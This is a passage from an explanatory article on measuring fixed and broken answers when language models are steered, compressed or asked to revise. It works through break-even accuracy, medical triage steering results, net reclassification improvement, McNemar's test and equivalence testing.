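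Of the 200 errors, 153 changed, but only 107 of those became right. With four possible actions, steering can move a model from one wrong action to another. Li and Li illustrate this with a model that was about to search for flights and, after steering, asks the user for more information instead. If the user forgot to give a departure city, asking is correct. If the user wants something that none of the tools can provide, the model should have declined, so one error has replaced another. If the user already gave all the details, steering has broken a correct decision. The same change in behaviour therefore changes the number of right answers by +1, 0 and −1 respectively.

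A wrong answer can't change to another wrong answer when there are only two options, because the only other option is right. With more options, the share of changed errors that became right is worth reporting. Here it was 107 of 153, or 70%. On another model, Qwen3-8B, Li and Li compared steering with a simpler method that adjusts the scores of the four actions directly. The overall net gain was 40 for steering and 39 for the simpler method. Steering changed 14 of the targeted errors to a different error and the simpler method changed 21, but this difference was not statistically significant.

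### Two denominators for the same 52 decisions

Phi-3.5-mini made 264 correct decisions before steering. Steering broke 52 of them, which is 19.7% of the 264 but 55.9% of the 93 that the router intervened on. The first percentage is lower because it also counts the 171 correct decisions that the router left unchanged.

The rate among all correct decisions measures what a user loses overall, as long as the test resembles real use. The rate among touched decisions measures the risk when steering acts on a model that was already right, and for Phi-3.5-mini it was slightly over half. If the router fires more often in real use than it did on the test, the loss among all correct decisions will rise, and only the touched rate indicates that risk in advance. A very selective router can keep the overall rate low even if steering ruins most of the correct decisions it reaches.

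When Li and Li raised the router's confidence threshold to 0.9, more than half of the decisions still broke. The router was about as confident in decisions that broke as in those that survived.

Across five runs of the whole procedure with different random seeds, the net gain stayed between 53 and 67, but the number of broken decisions ranged from 16 to 52. Net gain alone would make the five resulting versions look nearly interchangeable. The seed was not the only difference, because the threshold and steering strength were also chosen separately in three of the runs.

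### Three models and three verdicts

In three further models, Li and Li used steering to target one kind of error, calling a tool when the model should decline. They set ten conditions before looking at the test data and approved the steering only if it met all ten. More than half of the errors that changed had to become right, more of the targeted errors had to become right than turn into other errors, and no more than 5% of all correct decisions could become wrong. Each of these had to hold for both the measured value and the pessimistic end of its 95% confidence interval. The steering also had to beat 59 random vectors of the same size, which it did in all three models.

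| | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted errors | 87 | 124 | 96 |
| Became right | 38 | 37 | 17 |
| Became a different error | 14 | 27 | 10 |
| Share of changed errors that became right | 73% | 58% | 63% |
| Pessimistic end of that share | 60% | 46% | 44% |
| Correct decisions touched | 6 | 50 | 11 |
| Of those, broken | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Verdict | Approved | Declined | Declined |

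Qwen3-4B and Gemma-2-9B failed because too few of their wrong answers changed. Most of those that did change became correct, but with so few cases the true share could have been below half. Overall net gain would not have predicted the verdicts, since Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B had different outcomes with net gains of 39 and 40 decisions.

The approval of Qwen3-8B is weak evidence that the steering is harmless. None of the model's 211 correct decisions broke, but the router had intervened on only six of them, so the true break rate among such decisions could be as high as 39%. The evidence is better for Qwen3-4B, which Li and Li declined, because one break in 50 interventions puts the upper limit at about 9%.

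In Qwen3-8B, Li and Li also removed the router and applied the vector in every case where the model was about to call a tool. This broke 29 of 176 correct decisions (16.5%). Six cases are too few to show whether the router avoids the more fragile decisions, though it may well do so.

Li and Li set the 5% limit for all correct decisions before the test and kept it afterwards. They acknowledge that none of the three models would have passed if the limit had applied to touched decisions instead. They calculate that showing a touched break rate below 5% takes at least 59 touched correct decisions with no breaks. The test's labels are machine-generated and they did not recheck them, so some of the decisions they counted as fixed or broken may be mislabelled.

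## Weighting fixed and broken answers when the test set is unbalanced

The same change can raise accuracy on one test and lower it on another, even if it fixes and breaks answers at the same rates on both. The outcome depends on how many answers the baseline model already gets right. Call that share a, the fix rate f and the break rate b. A share 1 − a of the answers were wrong before, so fixed answers make up (1 − a) × f of the test and broken ones a × b:

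change in accuracy = (1 − a) × f − a × b

The earlier example of 1,000 questions had a = 80%, f = 40% and b = 7.5%, which gives 8% − 6%, the two points gained. At other baselines, the same two rates give different results:

| Baseline accuracy | Fixed per 1,000 | Broken per 1,000 | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 200 | 38 | +16 points |
| 80% | 80 | 60 | +2 points |
| 84.2% | 63 | 63 | 0 |
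| 95% | 20 | 71 | −5 points |

A better model has fewer errors to fix and more right answers to lose. The change breaks even when (1 − a) × f equals a × b, and solving for a gives:

break-even baseline accuracy = f ÷ (f + b)

For these rates that is 0.40 ÷ 0.475, or about 84%. Below that baseline the change helps, and above it the change hurts.

*Correction and Corruption* expresses the same condition as a multiplier. For accuracy to rise, the fix rate must be more than a ÷ (1 − a) times the break rate, where a is the baseline accuracy. The multiplier is 3 at a baseline of 75% and 19 at 95%. So if a model is right 95% of the time, a change that breaks more than one in 19 of its right answers will lower its accuracy even if it fixes every error.

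*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) reports counts from open-weight models that reconsidered their answers. Asking a model to reconsider doesn't change the model, but the arithmetic is the same.

| Model and test | Right before | Fix rate | Break rate | Break-even | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, maths problems | 17.4% | 35.0% | 19.1% | 65% | +25.5 points |
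| Llama-3.1-70B, yes/no questions | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | 87% | −1.1 points |
| Olmo-3.1-32B, yes/no questions | 85.8% | 20.7% | 1.4% | 94% | +1.7 points |

The two Llama models fixed the same share of their errors, and the larger one broke a much smaller share of its right answers. The larger model still lost accuracy because its starting accuracy was slightly above the break-even point, where fixed and broken answers cancel out. Olmo fixed a smaller share of its errors than either Llama model but broke so few right answers that its accuracy rose.

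### Test sets enriched with known failures

Developers often build a test around the known failures they want to fix. Suppose a support assistant is right 95% of the time, and its developer tests a change on 500 questions it got wrong and 500 it got right, so baseline accuracy on the test is 50%. With the rates above, accuracy rises 16 points on the test but falls 5 points in use. A test made up only of failures would show a gain of 40 points and could not detect any broken answers.

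Enriching a test is still useful because a random sample of 1,000 questions would contain only about 50 errors, too few to measure the fix rate well. The developer can measure f and b on the enriched test, measure a on a random sample of real questions, and put all three into the formula.

This works only if the rates f and b are the same on the test as in use. Apart from chance, they will be if the 500 failures and 500 successes are random samples of all the failures and all the successes in use. They may differ if the failures are the ones users complained about most, or if the successes are unusually easy questions. The rates can also change when the baseline model does. In Zhang's figures, the weaker Llama model broke 19% of its right answers and the stronger one 5%, although the two were given different tests.

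*Correction and Corruption* tested how well the rates predict accuracy when the mix of questions changes. Mistral, a small open model, solved arithmetic problems at five levels of complexity, then solved them again with a worked solution from another model in the prompt. A single pair of rates for all levels predicted the new accuracy to within 0.8 points on fresh problems with the same mix. When the test contained only one level, the prediction was off by 7.1 points on average. Using separate rates for each level cut the error to 3.8 points, still larger than many of the gains developers hope to detect.

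The break rate can also depend on what else is in the prompt. In another experiment from the same paper, a model revised 357 programs that already worked. It broke 28 of them when the prompt contained only the task and the program, and 100 when the prompt also included material from a second model. A break rate measured with short prompts may therefore underestimate the rate in an application that adds documents to every request.

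Some evidence for constant rates comes from a narrower setting. In *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had eight models reconsider the same questions for five rounds. If f and b stay constant, each round moves accuracy closer to the break-even point, f ÷ (f + b), multiplying the remaining gap by 1 − f − b. Rates measured in one round closely predicted the later rounds, and changing the starting accuracy did not change the final accuracy. But the questions and the model stayed the same across rounds, so these results don't show whether the rates will hold for new users.

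A change can still help a model above the break-even point if it is applied selectively to wrong answers. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) gives the condition for a check that decides which answers the model should revise. The check must flag wrong answers at more than a × b ÷ ((1 − a) × f) times the rate at which it flags right ones. At a baseline of 95%, with f = 40% and b = 7.5%, that factor is about 3.6. Li and Li's tool-choice steering gained overall because only 32% of the decisions it touched were right to begin with.

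### Steering models to notice medical hazards

The mix of cases matters a great deal in medical triage, the sorting of patients by urgency, because urgent cases are rare in real use but common in tests. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tried to make two models detect hazards they had missed.

The test had 400 short case descriptions, or vignettes. A physician wrote 200 of them, and 132 of these contained a hazard, such as an overdose or a dangerous drug interaction. The other 200 were real messages about patients in Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people on low incomes, and only 12 of those contained a hazard. In total, 144 cases contained a hazard and 256 were benign. Three physicians independently labelled every case.

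The models replied in free text, and a program counted a hazard as detected if the reply contained a phrase such as "call 911" or "call your doctor". Steerling-8B, a model that passes its computation through 33,732 named medical concepts, detected 51 of the 144 hazards and raised 78 false alarms. Qwen 2.5 7B, a general-purpose model, detected 65 hazards and raised 40 false alarms.

Basu and colleagues tried four methods:

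- **Concept steering** (Steerling-8B) sets 20 hazard-related concepts to chosen values. One variant sets them to zero. Another, TP-P95, sets each concept to the 95th percentile of its values in hazards that the model had detected.
- **Sparse autoencoder steering** (Qwen) uses a second network to split the activations into 16,384 features, then fixes the 20 features most associated with hazards at their average level in detected hazards.
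- **Activation patching** (Qwen) adds a vector at layer 22 that points from the average activations of missed hazards to those of detected ones.
- **Truthfulness vector steering** (Qwen) does nearly the same thing one layer later.

The counts below cover only the hazards, and for Steerling only those in the physician-written cases. Steerling had missed 85 of these and detected 47. Qwen had missed 79 hazards and detected 65.

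| Model and method | Fixed | Broken | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling: hazard concepts set to zero | 17 | 25 | −8 |
| Steerling: TP-P95 | 19 | 24 | −5 |
| Steerling: random concepts set to zero (control) | 26 | 29 | −3 |
| Qwen: sparse autoencoder | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen: activation patching, strength 1 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Qwen: activation patching, strength 5 | 16 | 5 | +11 |
| Qwen: truthfulness vector, strength 1 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
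| Qwen: truthfulness vector, strength 10 | 19 | 4 | +15 |
| Qwen: random vector, strength 1 (control) | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Qwen: random vector, strength 5 (control) | 3 | 9 | −6 |

On Steerling, random concepts did about as well as hazard concepts. Basu and colleagues conclude that the corrections came from disturbing the model in general. The best of the five levels they tried for the hazard concepts was zero, which fits this conclusion because zero ought to make the model less alert to hazards.

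Sampling noise may explain even more. Basu and colleagues sampled the baseline replies at temperature 1, which makes them vary between runs, and Steerling detected 36% of the physician-written hazards. If it had a 36% chance of detecting each hazard on every run, rerunning the unchanged model would fix about 30 answers and break about 30. The random control fixed 26 and broke 29, but Basu and colleagues report no rerun of the unchanged model to compare it with.

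The baseline run for Qwen used temperature 1, but in the patching and vector experiments Qwen always picked the most probable token, so some answers may have changed for that reason alone. Patching, the truthfulness vector and the random vector each fixed exactly as many hazards as it broke at strength 1, so there is no sign that the direction of the vector mattered.

The results at higher strengths are more convincing. At strength 5, the truthfulness vector had a net gain of 10, while the random vector had a net loss of 6. Basu and colleagues ran out of computing time before they could test a random vector at strength 10, where they got their best result.

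Oddly, steering with the sparse autoencoder changed nothing. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the steering, but a software fault that kept the steering from taking effect would produce the same result.

They also trained a simple classifier on Qwen's activations, and it ranked hazards above benign cases 98% of the time. They take this as a sign that the model contains knowledge it doesn't use. But 132 of the 144 hazards came from the physician and 188 of the 256 benign cases came from real messages, so the classifier could have scored well partly by recognising writing style.

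### Counts and differences of rates

The Steerling results can be ranked in two ways, and the order changes. By net count, setting random concepts to zero (−3) beats TP-P95 (−5). The other way is to subtract the break rate from the fix rate:

| | Fix rate | Break rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| TP-P95 | 19 of 85 = 22% | 24 of 47 = 51% | −29 points |
| Random concepts set to zero | 26 of 85 = 31% | 29 of 47 = 62% | −31 points |

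Subtracting the break rate from the fix rate puts TP-P95 ahead of the random control, even though the control fixed seven more hazards and broke only five more. Each fixed hazard adds 1/85 to the fix rate, while each broken one adds 1/47 to the break rate, so a broken answer counts 1.8 times as much as a fixed one. Nobody chose that weight, which is the number of missed hazards divided by the number of detected ones.

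The difference f − b is twice the change in accuracy the formula gives at a baseline of 50%. Ranking the methods by f − b therefore treats Steerling as if it had detected half the hazards, when it had detected 36%. The ranking switches between these two baselines, at about 44%.

For the 132 hazards tested, the count is the right measure. Neither method works well, though, and a difference of two hazards could easily be chance. Basu and colleagues report differences of rates for Steerling and counts for Qwen in the same comparison, so a reader can't compare the figures directly. The truthfulness vector's +15 would be +18 points as a difference of rates.

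### Missing false alarms

All these counts leave out the 256 benign cases. Basu and colleagues write that they computed specificity, the share of benign cases that a model correctly leaves alone, for every condition. But they report it only for the unsteered models, even in the appendix.

The omission matters because the truthfulness vector points from replies that raised no alarm to replies that did. Adding it might help Qwen tell hazards from benign cases, or it might only make Qwen more likely to raise an alarm in every case. Either effect would fix missed hazards. A model that answered "call 911" to every message would fix all 79 missed hazards and break no correct hazard answers, but it would also raise 256 false alarms.

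Basu and colleagues report that the vector points partly in the direction that separates benign cases from hazards, with a similarity of 0.50, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. So steering may well have pushed some benign messages towards an alarm too.

The 24% fix rate is also probably higher than the vector would achieve on new messages. Basu and colleagues built the vector from the 65 detected and 79 missed hazards, then tested it on the same 144, and they describe no held-out cases. Each activation vector in Qwen has 3,584 numbers, so with only 144 cases, even a vector built from a random split into two groups would tend to separate those particular cases. For Steerling, they did leave each case out when choosing its concepts.

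### The parser caveat

The parser may have counted many detected hazards as misses. The prompt said that a care coordinator had shared the message, so Qwen often wrote something like "contact the patient's healthcare provider", which wasn't on the keyword list. With a refined parser, the unsteered model's count of detected hazards rose from 65 to 105 of 144.

*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) reports that six leading models seemed to recommend too little urgency 50% of the time when they answered in free text, and 21% of the time when they had to pick a letter for the same input. All the free-text answers counted as misses had recommended same-day care.

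The parser can bias the measured effect of steering, although Basu and colleagues argue that it doesn't because it treats steered and unsteered replies alike. If steering changes "contact the patient's healthcare provider" to "call your doctor", the original parser counts the answer as fixed even though the advice is the same. *The Calibration Floor* therefore separates gains in content from gains in format.

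Even if the fix and break rates are correct, the higher baseline shrinks the gain. At strength 10, the truthfulness vector fixed 24.1% of missed hazards and broke 6.2% of detected ones, so fixes and breaks would cancel out at a baseline detection rate of about 80%. The net gain is 15 hazards when 45% are detected beforehand, but the same rates would give a net gain of about three at 73%.

### The same steering on 1,000 real messages

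Prevalence is the share of cases of a given kind, here hazards. It was 36% in the whole test but 6% among the real messages (12 of 200, so the true figure is uncertain). With two kinds of case, the change in accuracy is the sum of what happens to each:

net change in right decisions = hazards fixed − hazards broken + false alarms removed − false alarms added

Suppose that a set of 1,000 messages contains 60 hazards and 940 benign cases, and that the truthfulness vector fixes and breaks the same shares of the hazards as it did in the study. Qwen had correctly left alone 170 of 188 benign cases on real messages, and the same rate here would be 850 of 940.

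The share of those that would become false alarms is missing. Suppose, hypothetically, that it is 4% and that steering removes none of the existing false alarms.

| | 400 study cases | 1,000 real messages |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards | 144 | 60 |
| Hazards fixed | 19 | 8 |
| Hazards broken | 4 | 2 |
| Benign cases right before | 216 | 850 |
| New false alarms (hypothetical 4%) | 9 | 34 |
| Net change in right decisions | +6 | −28 |

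The same steering results in six more correct decisions on the study's mix of cases but 28 fewer on the real mix. On the study's mix, accuracy would rise as long as steering turned less than 6.9% of the correctly handled benign cases into false alarms. On the real mix, the limit is 0.7%, or about six messages in 850. A developer therefore needs to measure the false-alarm rate quite precisely on benign messages before using such a vector, because a test on hazards alone can't measure that rate.

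### Cost weights and balanced accuracy

Counting every decision equally is a poor choice if it treats a missed overdose as no worse than an unnecessary phone call. With steering, the model detects a net 6.25 more hazards (before rounding) in the 1,000 messages and raises 34 more false alarms. Steering is therefore worthwhile if missing a hazard is at least 5.4 times as bad as raising a false alarm. Many clinicians would probably accept that tradeoff for a possible overdose, but a service that sends an ambulance after every alarm might not.

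A weight can also reflect the direction of a change, since users may mind losing a right answer more than they value gaining one. Zhang uses the symbol λ for the cost of a broken answer relative to the value of a fixed one:

weighted change = (1 − a) × f − λ × a × b

The break-even baseline becomes f ÷ (f + λ × b). With λ = 2, it falls from 84% to 73% for the rates in the running example, and the gain of 20 answers at a baseline of 80% becomes a loss of 40 (80 − 2 × 60). The change to the model is worth keeping only if λ is below 80 ÷ 60, or about 1.3. Deciding whether λ is above or below this limit is often easier than agreeing on its exact value. Zhang's results all use λ = 1.

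Accuracy has another weakness when hazards are rare. A program that never raised an alarm would be right on 94% of the real messages, while Qwen was right on 86.5%. Balanced accuracy avoids rewarding such a program by averaging two figures:

balanced accuracy = (share of hazards detected + share of benign cases left alone) ÷ 2

The silent program scores 50% on this measure, and Qwen scores about 58% on the real messages.

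Balanced accuracy doesn't change with prevalence, provided the model's accuracy on each kind of case stays the same. With the hypothetical 4%, steering raises balanced accuracy by about 3.5 points in the study and by 3.4 points on the real mix, even though it loses 28 right decisions there.

Balanced accuracy has that stability because its implicit weighting of errors changes with the mix. In the real mix, with 60 hazards and 940 non-hazards, one more detected hazard adds 1/60 to the share of hazards caught, while one more false alarm takes 1/940 from the share of non-hazards correctly cleared. Balanced accuracy therefore treats a missed hazard as 15.7 times as bad as a false alarm, compared with only 1.8 times in the study's mix. An evaluator who thinks a missed hazard is about five times as bad would reject the steering on the real mix, although balanced accuracy favours it.

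### Net reclassification improvement

Medical statisticians argued over the same problem when they compared programs that predict disease. In 2008 Pencina and colleagues proposed the net reclassification improvement, or NRI, to measure whether adding a new test result to a risk model moves patients into better risk categories. About 800 papers had used it and cited the proposal by the time of a critical review, Kerr, Wang and colleagues (2013), in *Net Reclassification Indices for Evaluating Risk Prediction Instruments*. The formula is:

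NRI = P(up | event) − P(down | event) + P(down | nonevent) − P(up | nonevent)

An event is a patient who has the disease or will get it, and a nonevent is any other patient. "Up" means the new model puts the patient in a higher risk category than the old model did. P(up | event) is the share of events that move up.

With two categories, the first two terms give the change in the share of events detected, and the last two give the change in the share of nonevents correctly left alone. The NRI is therefore twice the change in balanced accuracy. It differs from the fix rate minus the break rate because both event terms are divided by the total number of events. For the hypothetical 1,000 messages, the NRI is 0.104 − 0.036, or about +0.07, despite the 28 lost decisions.

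Kerr and colleagues describe a real case of this kind. Researchers followed 5,878 people for a median of 5.8 years, and 209 of them (3.6%) had a coronary event such as a heart attack. Adding a measure of calcium in the heart's arteries to the usual risk factors gave an NRI of 0.164 at a threshold of 10% risk over five years, with an event part of +0.191 and a nonevent part of −0.027. But because events were rare, in a group of 10,000 people the new model would correctly move about 69 more people with events above the threshold and wrongly move about 260 more people without events above it. Weighted by prevalence, the result is a loss of about 0.02.

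The calcium score may still be useful, since finding 69 future heart patients may well be worth 260 unnecessary treatments, but the plain NRI doesn't show this trade-off. People also misread the NRI as the proportion of patients who move to a better category, although its maximum is 2. Kerr and colleagues don't recommend the prevalence-weighted version either, because it still combines two kinds of improvement with different consequences. They would report the event and nonevent parts separately.

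Pencina and colleagues offered a weighted NRI in 2011, which multiplies each part by its prevalence and by the savings from classifying such a patient correctly. For two categories, Kerr and colleagues point out that it equals the change in an existing measure called net benefit:

net benefit = B × P(event) × P(high | event) − C × P(nonevent) × P(high | nonevent)

B is the benefit of treating someone who would otherwise have an event, and C is the cost of treating someone who wouldn't. "High" means the model classifies the person as high risk. Kerr and colleagues prefer the improvement in net benefit if a single number is needed.

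For the 1,000 messages, let C = 1 for each false alarm. If detecting a hazard is worth 10 false alarms, steering improves the total by about 62 − 34 = 28. If it is worth 3, the total falls by about 15. The prevalence and the weights are both stated, so a reader who disagrees with either can substitute another number.

*The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, a paper about a different measure, says that the NRI "has since been debunked". Some criticism of the NRI concerns a version without categories, which counts any rise or fall in predicted risk, however small. Kerr and colleagues warn that this version can make a useless test result look informative, even on fresh data. An evaluator who counts every small rise in the probability of a right answer as an improvement may have the same problem.

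With three or more categories, the standard NRI also treats a move from high to low risk the same as one from high to medium, although the first may leave a patient with no treatment. In the triage study, advice to call an ambulance and advice to contact a doctor both count as detecting the hazard. If steering changed the advice from calling an ambulance to contacting a doctor for a patient with a severe allergic reaction, the count of broken answers would stay at zero.

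## Testing whether the difference is real and how many items that takes

In the running example, a model went from 800 right answers to 820 on 1,000 questions, a gain of two percentage points. On another 1,000 questions of the same kind, it might have gained four points or lost a little. Before concluding that the model improved, an evaluator needs to know how often chance alone would produce a difference that large.

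### Comparing the two runs item by item

Both models answered the same questions, so an easy set of questions raises both scores and a hard set lowers both. Most of this shared luck cancels when the evaluator subtracts one score from the other. A calculation that treats the scores as two separate samples misses this and overstates the uncertainty. With N items and a change in accuracy of d, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) is:

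standard error of d = √((churn − d²) ÷ N)

In the example, churn is 14% and d is 0.02, which gives 1.18 points. Treating the scores as separate samples gives 1.75 points.

### McNemar's exact test

The psychologist Quinn McNemar published the standard test for paired right-or-wrong results in 1947. The exact version works as follows:

1. Set aside every item that both models got right or both got wrong.
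2. Count the remaining items, n = fixed + broken.
3. Suppose that the change had no net effect. Each of the n items was then as likely to be fixed as broken, like a coin toss.
4. Calculate the probability that n tosses give a split at least as uneven as the real one, in either direction. This is the p-value.

If s is the smaller of the two counts, the formula is:

p = 2 × (C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,s)) ÷ 2ⁿ

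C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, and p is capped at 1. By convention, researchers call a result significant if p is below 0.05.

With 80 fixed and 60 broken answers, n is 140 and p is about 0.11, so the two-point gain could easily be luck. A split of 83 to 57 would have been significant. A two-point gain would be strong evidence of a real difference if it came from 20 fixed answers and no broken ones (p = 0.000002), but almost no evidence if it came from 200 fixed and 180 broken (p = 0.33).

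The truthfulness vector fixed 19 hazards and broke 4, which gives n = 23 and p = 0.0026. A split this uneven would rarely happen by chance. But Basu and colleagues built the vector from these same cases, so the p-value is too low.

The exact test also gives p-values that are somewhat too large. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, recommend the mid-p version, which counts the probability of the observed split at half weight. It lowers the p-value for 80 against 60 from 0.108 to 0.092, so the difference is still not significant at the 0.05 level.

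The noise floor doesn't bias McNemar's test, but it adds coin tosses, which make a real difference harder to see.

### Detecting degraded models

A developer who only wants to know whether a model got worse can use a one-sided version of the test, which counts only splits with at least as many broken answers as the observed split. In *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) tried this on 17 variants, most of them compressed, of four open models from Meta and Mistral. They used six benchmarks with 25,282 items in total, or 20,282 for the largest model.

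Kübler and colleagues combined the benchmarks in three ways. They pooled all the items into one test, tested the benchmark with the most significant drop (using simulation to correct for having picked the worst one), and merged the benchmarks' separate p-values with a standard formula. They flagged a variant if any of the three p-values was below 0.05.

Four of the variants should in theory have been identical to the original, because they differed only in hardware or serving software, or not at all. Between 1.3% and 2.8% of their answers switched between right and wrong, and the test flagged none of these variants. It flagged all three models with 4-bit weights. One of those had lost 39 points, which turned out to be a sign of a bug in the serving software.

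It also detected smaller losses. Doing the attention calculations in 8-bit numbers lowered the small Llama model's score by 0.79 points, with a pooled p-value of 0.00002, and the large Llama model's by 0.29 points. The evidence for the second drop is too weak to support Kübler and colleagues' claim that their tests can confidently attribute even a drop of 0.3% to real degradation. The large model had roughly 450 broken answers against 395 fixed ones, for a pooled p-value of 0.025, and one such p-value is not surprising among 17 variants. Their rule of flagging a variant when any of three tests is significant allows a false-alarm rate of up to 15%. It also flags a variant that lost only 0.11 points, with a pooled p-value of 0.21.

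Kübler and colleagues argue that churn is a poor warning sign of lost accuracy. Another 8-bit version of the small Llama model had churn of 8.7% and no loss of accuracy, while the version that lost 0.79 points had churn of 9.0%. I agree that churn can't separate these two on accuracy. But in the version with no loss, more than 4% of all answers went from right to wrong, several times as many as in the rerun of the unchanged model, and a user who relied on those answers would notice.

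### How many items a paired test needs

The number of items needed to detect a true change d also depends on churn:

items = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (churn − d²) ÷ d²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the change if it is real. Detecting a two-point gain with 14% churn takes about 2,740 items, nearly three times as many as in the example.

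In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) calculated how many items paired and unpaired tests would need for 40 comparisons between small open models. The unpaired test needed more items, by a median factor of 2.15. The saving from pairing should usually be larger when a fine-tuned, edited or steered model is compared with its own baseline, since the two tend to agree more than unrelated models do. Even with pairing, none of Kotawala's seven comparisons with a gap of two points or less had enough items, although every comparison with a gap above five points did.

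These formulas assume that the items are independent. If an evaluator asks about one edited fact in ten different wordings, the ten answers will probably change together and are worth much less than ten separate items. Kotawala gives a correction:

items needed = items needed if independent × (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here m is the average number of items in a group, and r is how strongly the changes within a group resemble each other, from 0 to 1. Even a small r matters when groups are large. On a test with 14 subjects and about 859 questions in each, r was only 0.036 for one pair of models, but that raised the number of items needed from 432 to 13,621, more than the test contained.

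Kübler and colleagues suggest saving computing time by dropping items that rarely change. They ran the original model ten times with some randomness and removed the items it always got right or always got wrong. The remaining items, a little over half of the test, contained 86% to 89% of the changed answers. This method suits a test of net change in a compressed model. It is a bad idea for a guard set because it removes the items the original model always gets right, and a wrong answer from the changed model on one of those items is the clearest evidence of damage.

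### What a high p-value leaves open

McNemar's test tests only for a net change. If as many answers are fixed as broken, the p-value is 1, however many answers switched. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) found a compressed model that scored exactly the same as the original on a 198-question geography test, with 34 answers broken and 34 fixed. The p-value of 1 is correct, since nothing suggests a net gain or loss, but about a third of the answers had switched between right and wrong.

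A high p-value doesn't show that two models are equally accurate, because a small test often gives a high p-value even when the models differ. *Outdated numeric values from Norwegian statutes and regulations in a further-trained model* (2026) compared Borealis 2 with Gemma 4, the model it was trained from. On the main measure, with 411 items, they differed by 0.2 points (p = 0.67). But the 95% confidence interval ran from −2.7 to +2.5 points, so a difference of two points in either direction remains possible.

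### Testing for equivalence

To show that two models are about equally accurate, the evaluator has to reverse the burden of proof. The usual method is called two one-sided tests, or TOST:

1. Before the run, declare a margin m, the largest change in accuracy that would not matter.
2. Test whether the data rule out a true loss of m or more.
3. Test whether the data rule out a true gain of m or more.
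4. Call the models equivalent within ±m only if both tests succeed at the 5% level.

This is the same as requiring the 90% confidence interval to lie entirely between −m and +m. In the running example, the interval is about 0.1 to 3.9 points. With a margin of two points, the equivalence test doesn't show that the models are equivalent, and McNemar's test didn't show that they differ either. A developer who cares only about losses can stop after the second step, which the example passes easily.

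Singh gives this formula for the number of items, assuming that the true change is zero:

items = ((1.645 + 0.842) × √churn ÷ m)²

With churn of 12% and a margin of two points, this is (2.487 × 0.346 ÷ 0.02)², or 1,855 items.

Singh describes this as giving 80% power, but the actual figure is about 60%. With 1,855 items, each of the two tests has a 20% chance of failing, and equivalence requires both to succeed. Replacing 0.842 with 1.282 gives each test a 10% chance of failing and the pair 80% power, and it raises the requirement to about 2,570 items. (The figure of 1,855 is right for a developer who only needs to rule out a loss.) The corrected formula gives these numbers:

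| Churn | Margin of 1 point | Margin of 2 points | Margin of 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4,282 | 1,071 | 476 |
| 12% | 10,277 | 2,570 | 1,142 |
| 20% | 17,128 | 4,282 | 1,904 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of items. The test also needs more items if the true change isn't zero. For example, if the changed model is one point worse, showing that it is within two points takes about 7,400 items at 12% churn.

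Evaluators have to choose the margin for an equivalence test before they see the results. *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026) set a margin of five points in advance and tested several models on 635 items. One system passed as equivalent to GPT-5.2, while another failed because it would have needed a margin of 12 points. An evaluator who instead looks for the smallest margin that the data would pass will always find one, and the result shows only which differences the data exclude, as *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) points out.

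### Singh's audit of compressed models

Compression is the best-measured kind of small change to a model, because people have published item-by-item results for dozens of compressed models and their originals. The churn figures from compression won't apply to fine-tuning, editing or steering, so a developer has to measure churn directly for those changes. The statistical problem is the same.

Singh collected 1,707 comparisons, each between a compressed model and its original on one task, for models with 1.3 to 405 billion parameters. Most came from a public leaderboard of 2023-era models, and 309 came from one company's newer releases. Median churn was 12.0% and the median net change in accuracy was 2.2 points, so churn was about five times the net change. The newer releases had about a third as much churn as the older models (4.8% against 13.7%), but their net change was also smaller, and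 the ratio of churn to net change was nearly the same.

The two models had exactly the same accuracy in 145 of the comparisons, but in 128 of those they got different items right. Median churn among the 145 was 7.2%. Some of this churn will be noise, which Singh's figures don't separate from the effects of compression.

Most of the published comparisons were too small to show either a difference or equivalence. McNemar's test found a difference in 27% of the older comparisons and 6% of the newer ones. With a margin of two points, only 5% of the older comparisons and 17% of the newer ones passed the equivalence test. About 70% of the older comparisons and 78% of the newer ones showed neither.

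Choosing between two compressed versions is harder still. Singh compared two methods of 4-bit compression, GPTQ and AWQ, on four models and two tests. Both methods use a sample of text to decide how to round the weights, and Singh repeated the compression with five different samples. In five of the eight model-test combinations, the better method depended on the sample. In one case, the two methods differed by 0.58 points on average, while 17.7% of the items switched between right and wrong. A developer choosing between two fine-tuned models or two steering vectors could run into the same problem.

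Singh then examined 17 claims, published in research papers, model cards and vendors' documentation, that a compressed model was as good as its original. One did not meet the rules for inclusion. None of the other 16 came with a margin declared in advance or item-by-item results for the tasks in question, although three came with item-by-item results for other tasks. Ten used only words such as "negligible", and six gave a number measured after the fact.

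Sample size was less of a problem. Five claims were reported in too little detail to assess, but ten of the other eleven used enough items for a margin of two points, even under the corrected formula. The exception was the original GPTQ paper, which used 1,838 items but needed 2,010 (about 2,780 under the corrected formula). Singh doesn't call any of the claims false.

The audit's count depends heavily on the margin. For ten days, Singh's published count of claims with too few items was four, because the analysis used each source's largest reported difference as its margin. Singh withdrew that reading, since a measured difference is not an agreed tolerance, and the count returned to one.

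A significance test does not protect against a bad answer parser. Singh scored the same 1,000 outputs of one small model on maths word problems with two answer-extraction filters from a popular testing program. Accuracy was 56.6% with one filter but 23.2% with the stricter one, which rejected answers such as "$18" because of the dollar sign. On a subset of 200 problems, switching to the strict filter changed 91 answers from right to wrong and none from wrong to right, more changes than compressing the model caused. That difference would be highly significant under McNemar's test, even though the model's text was identical.

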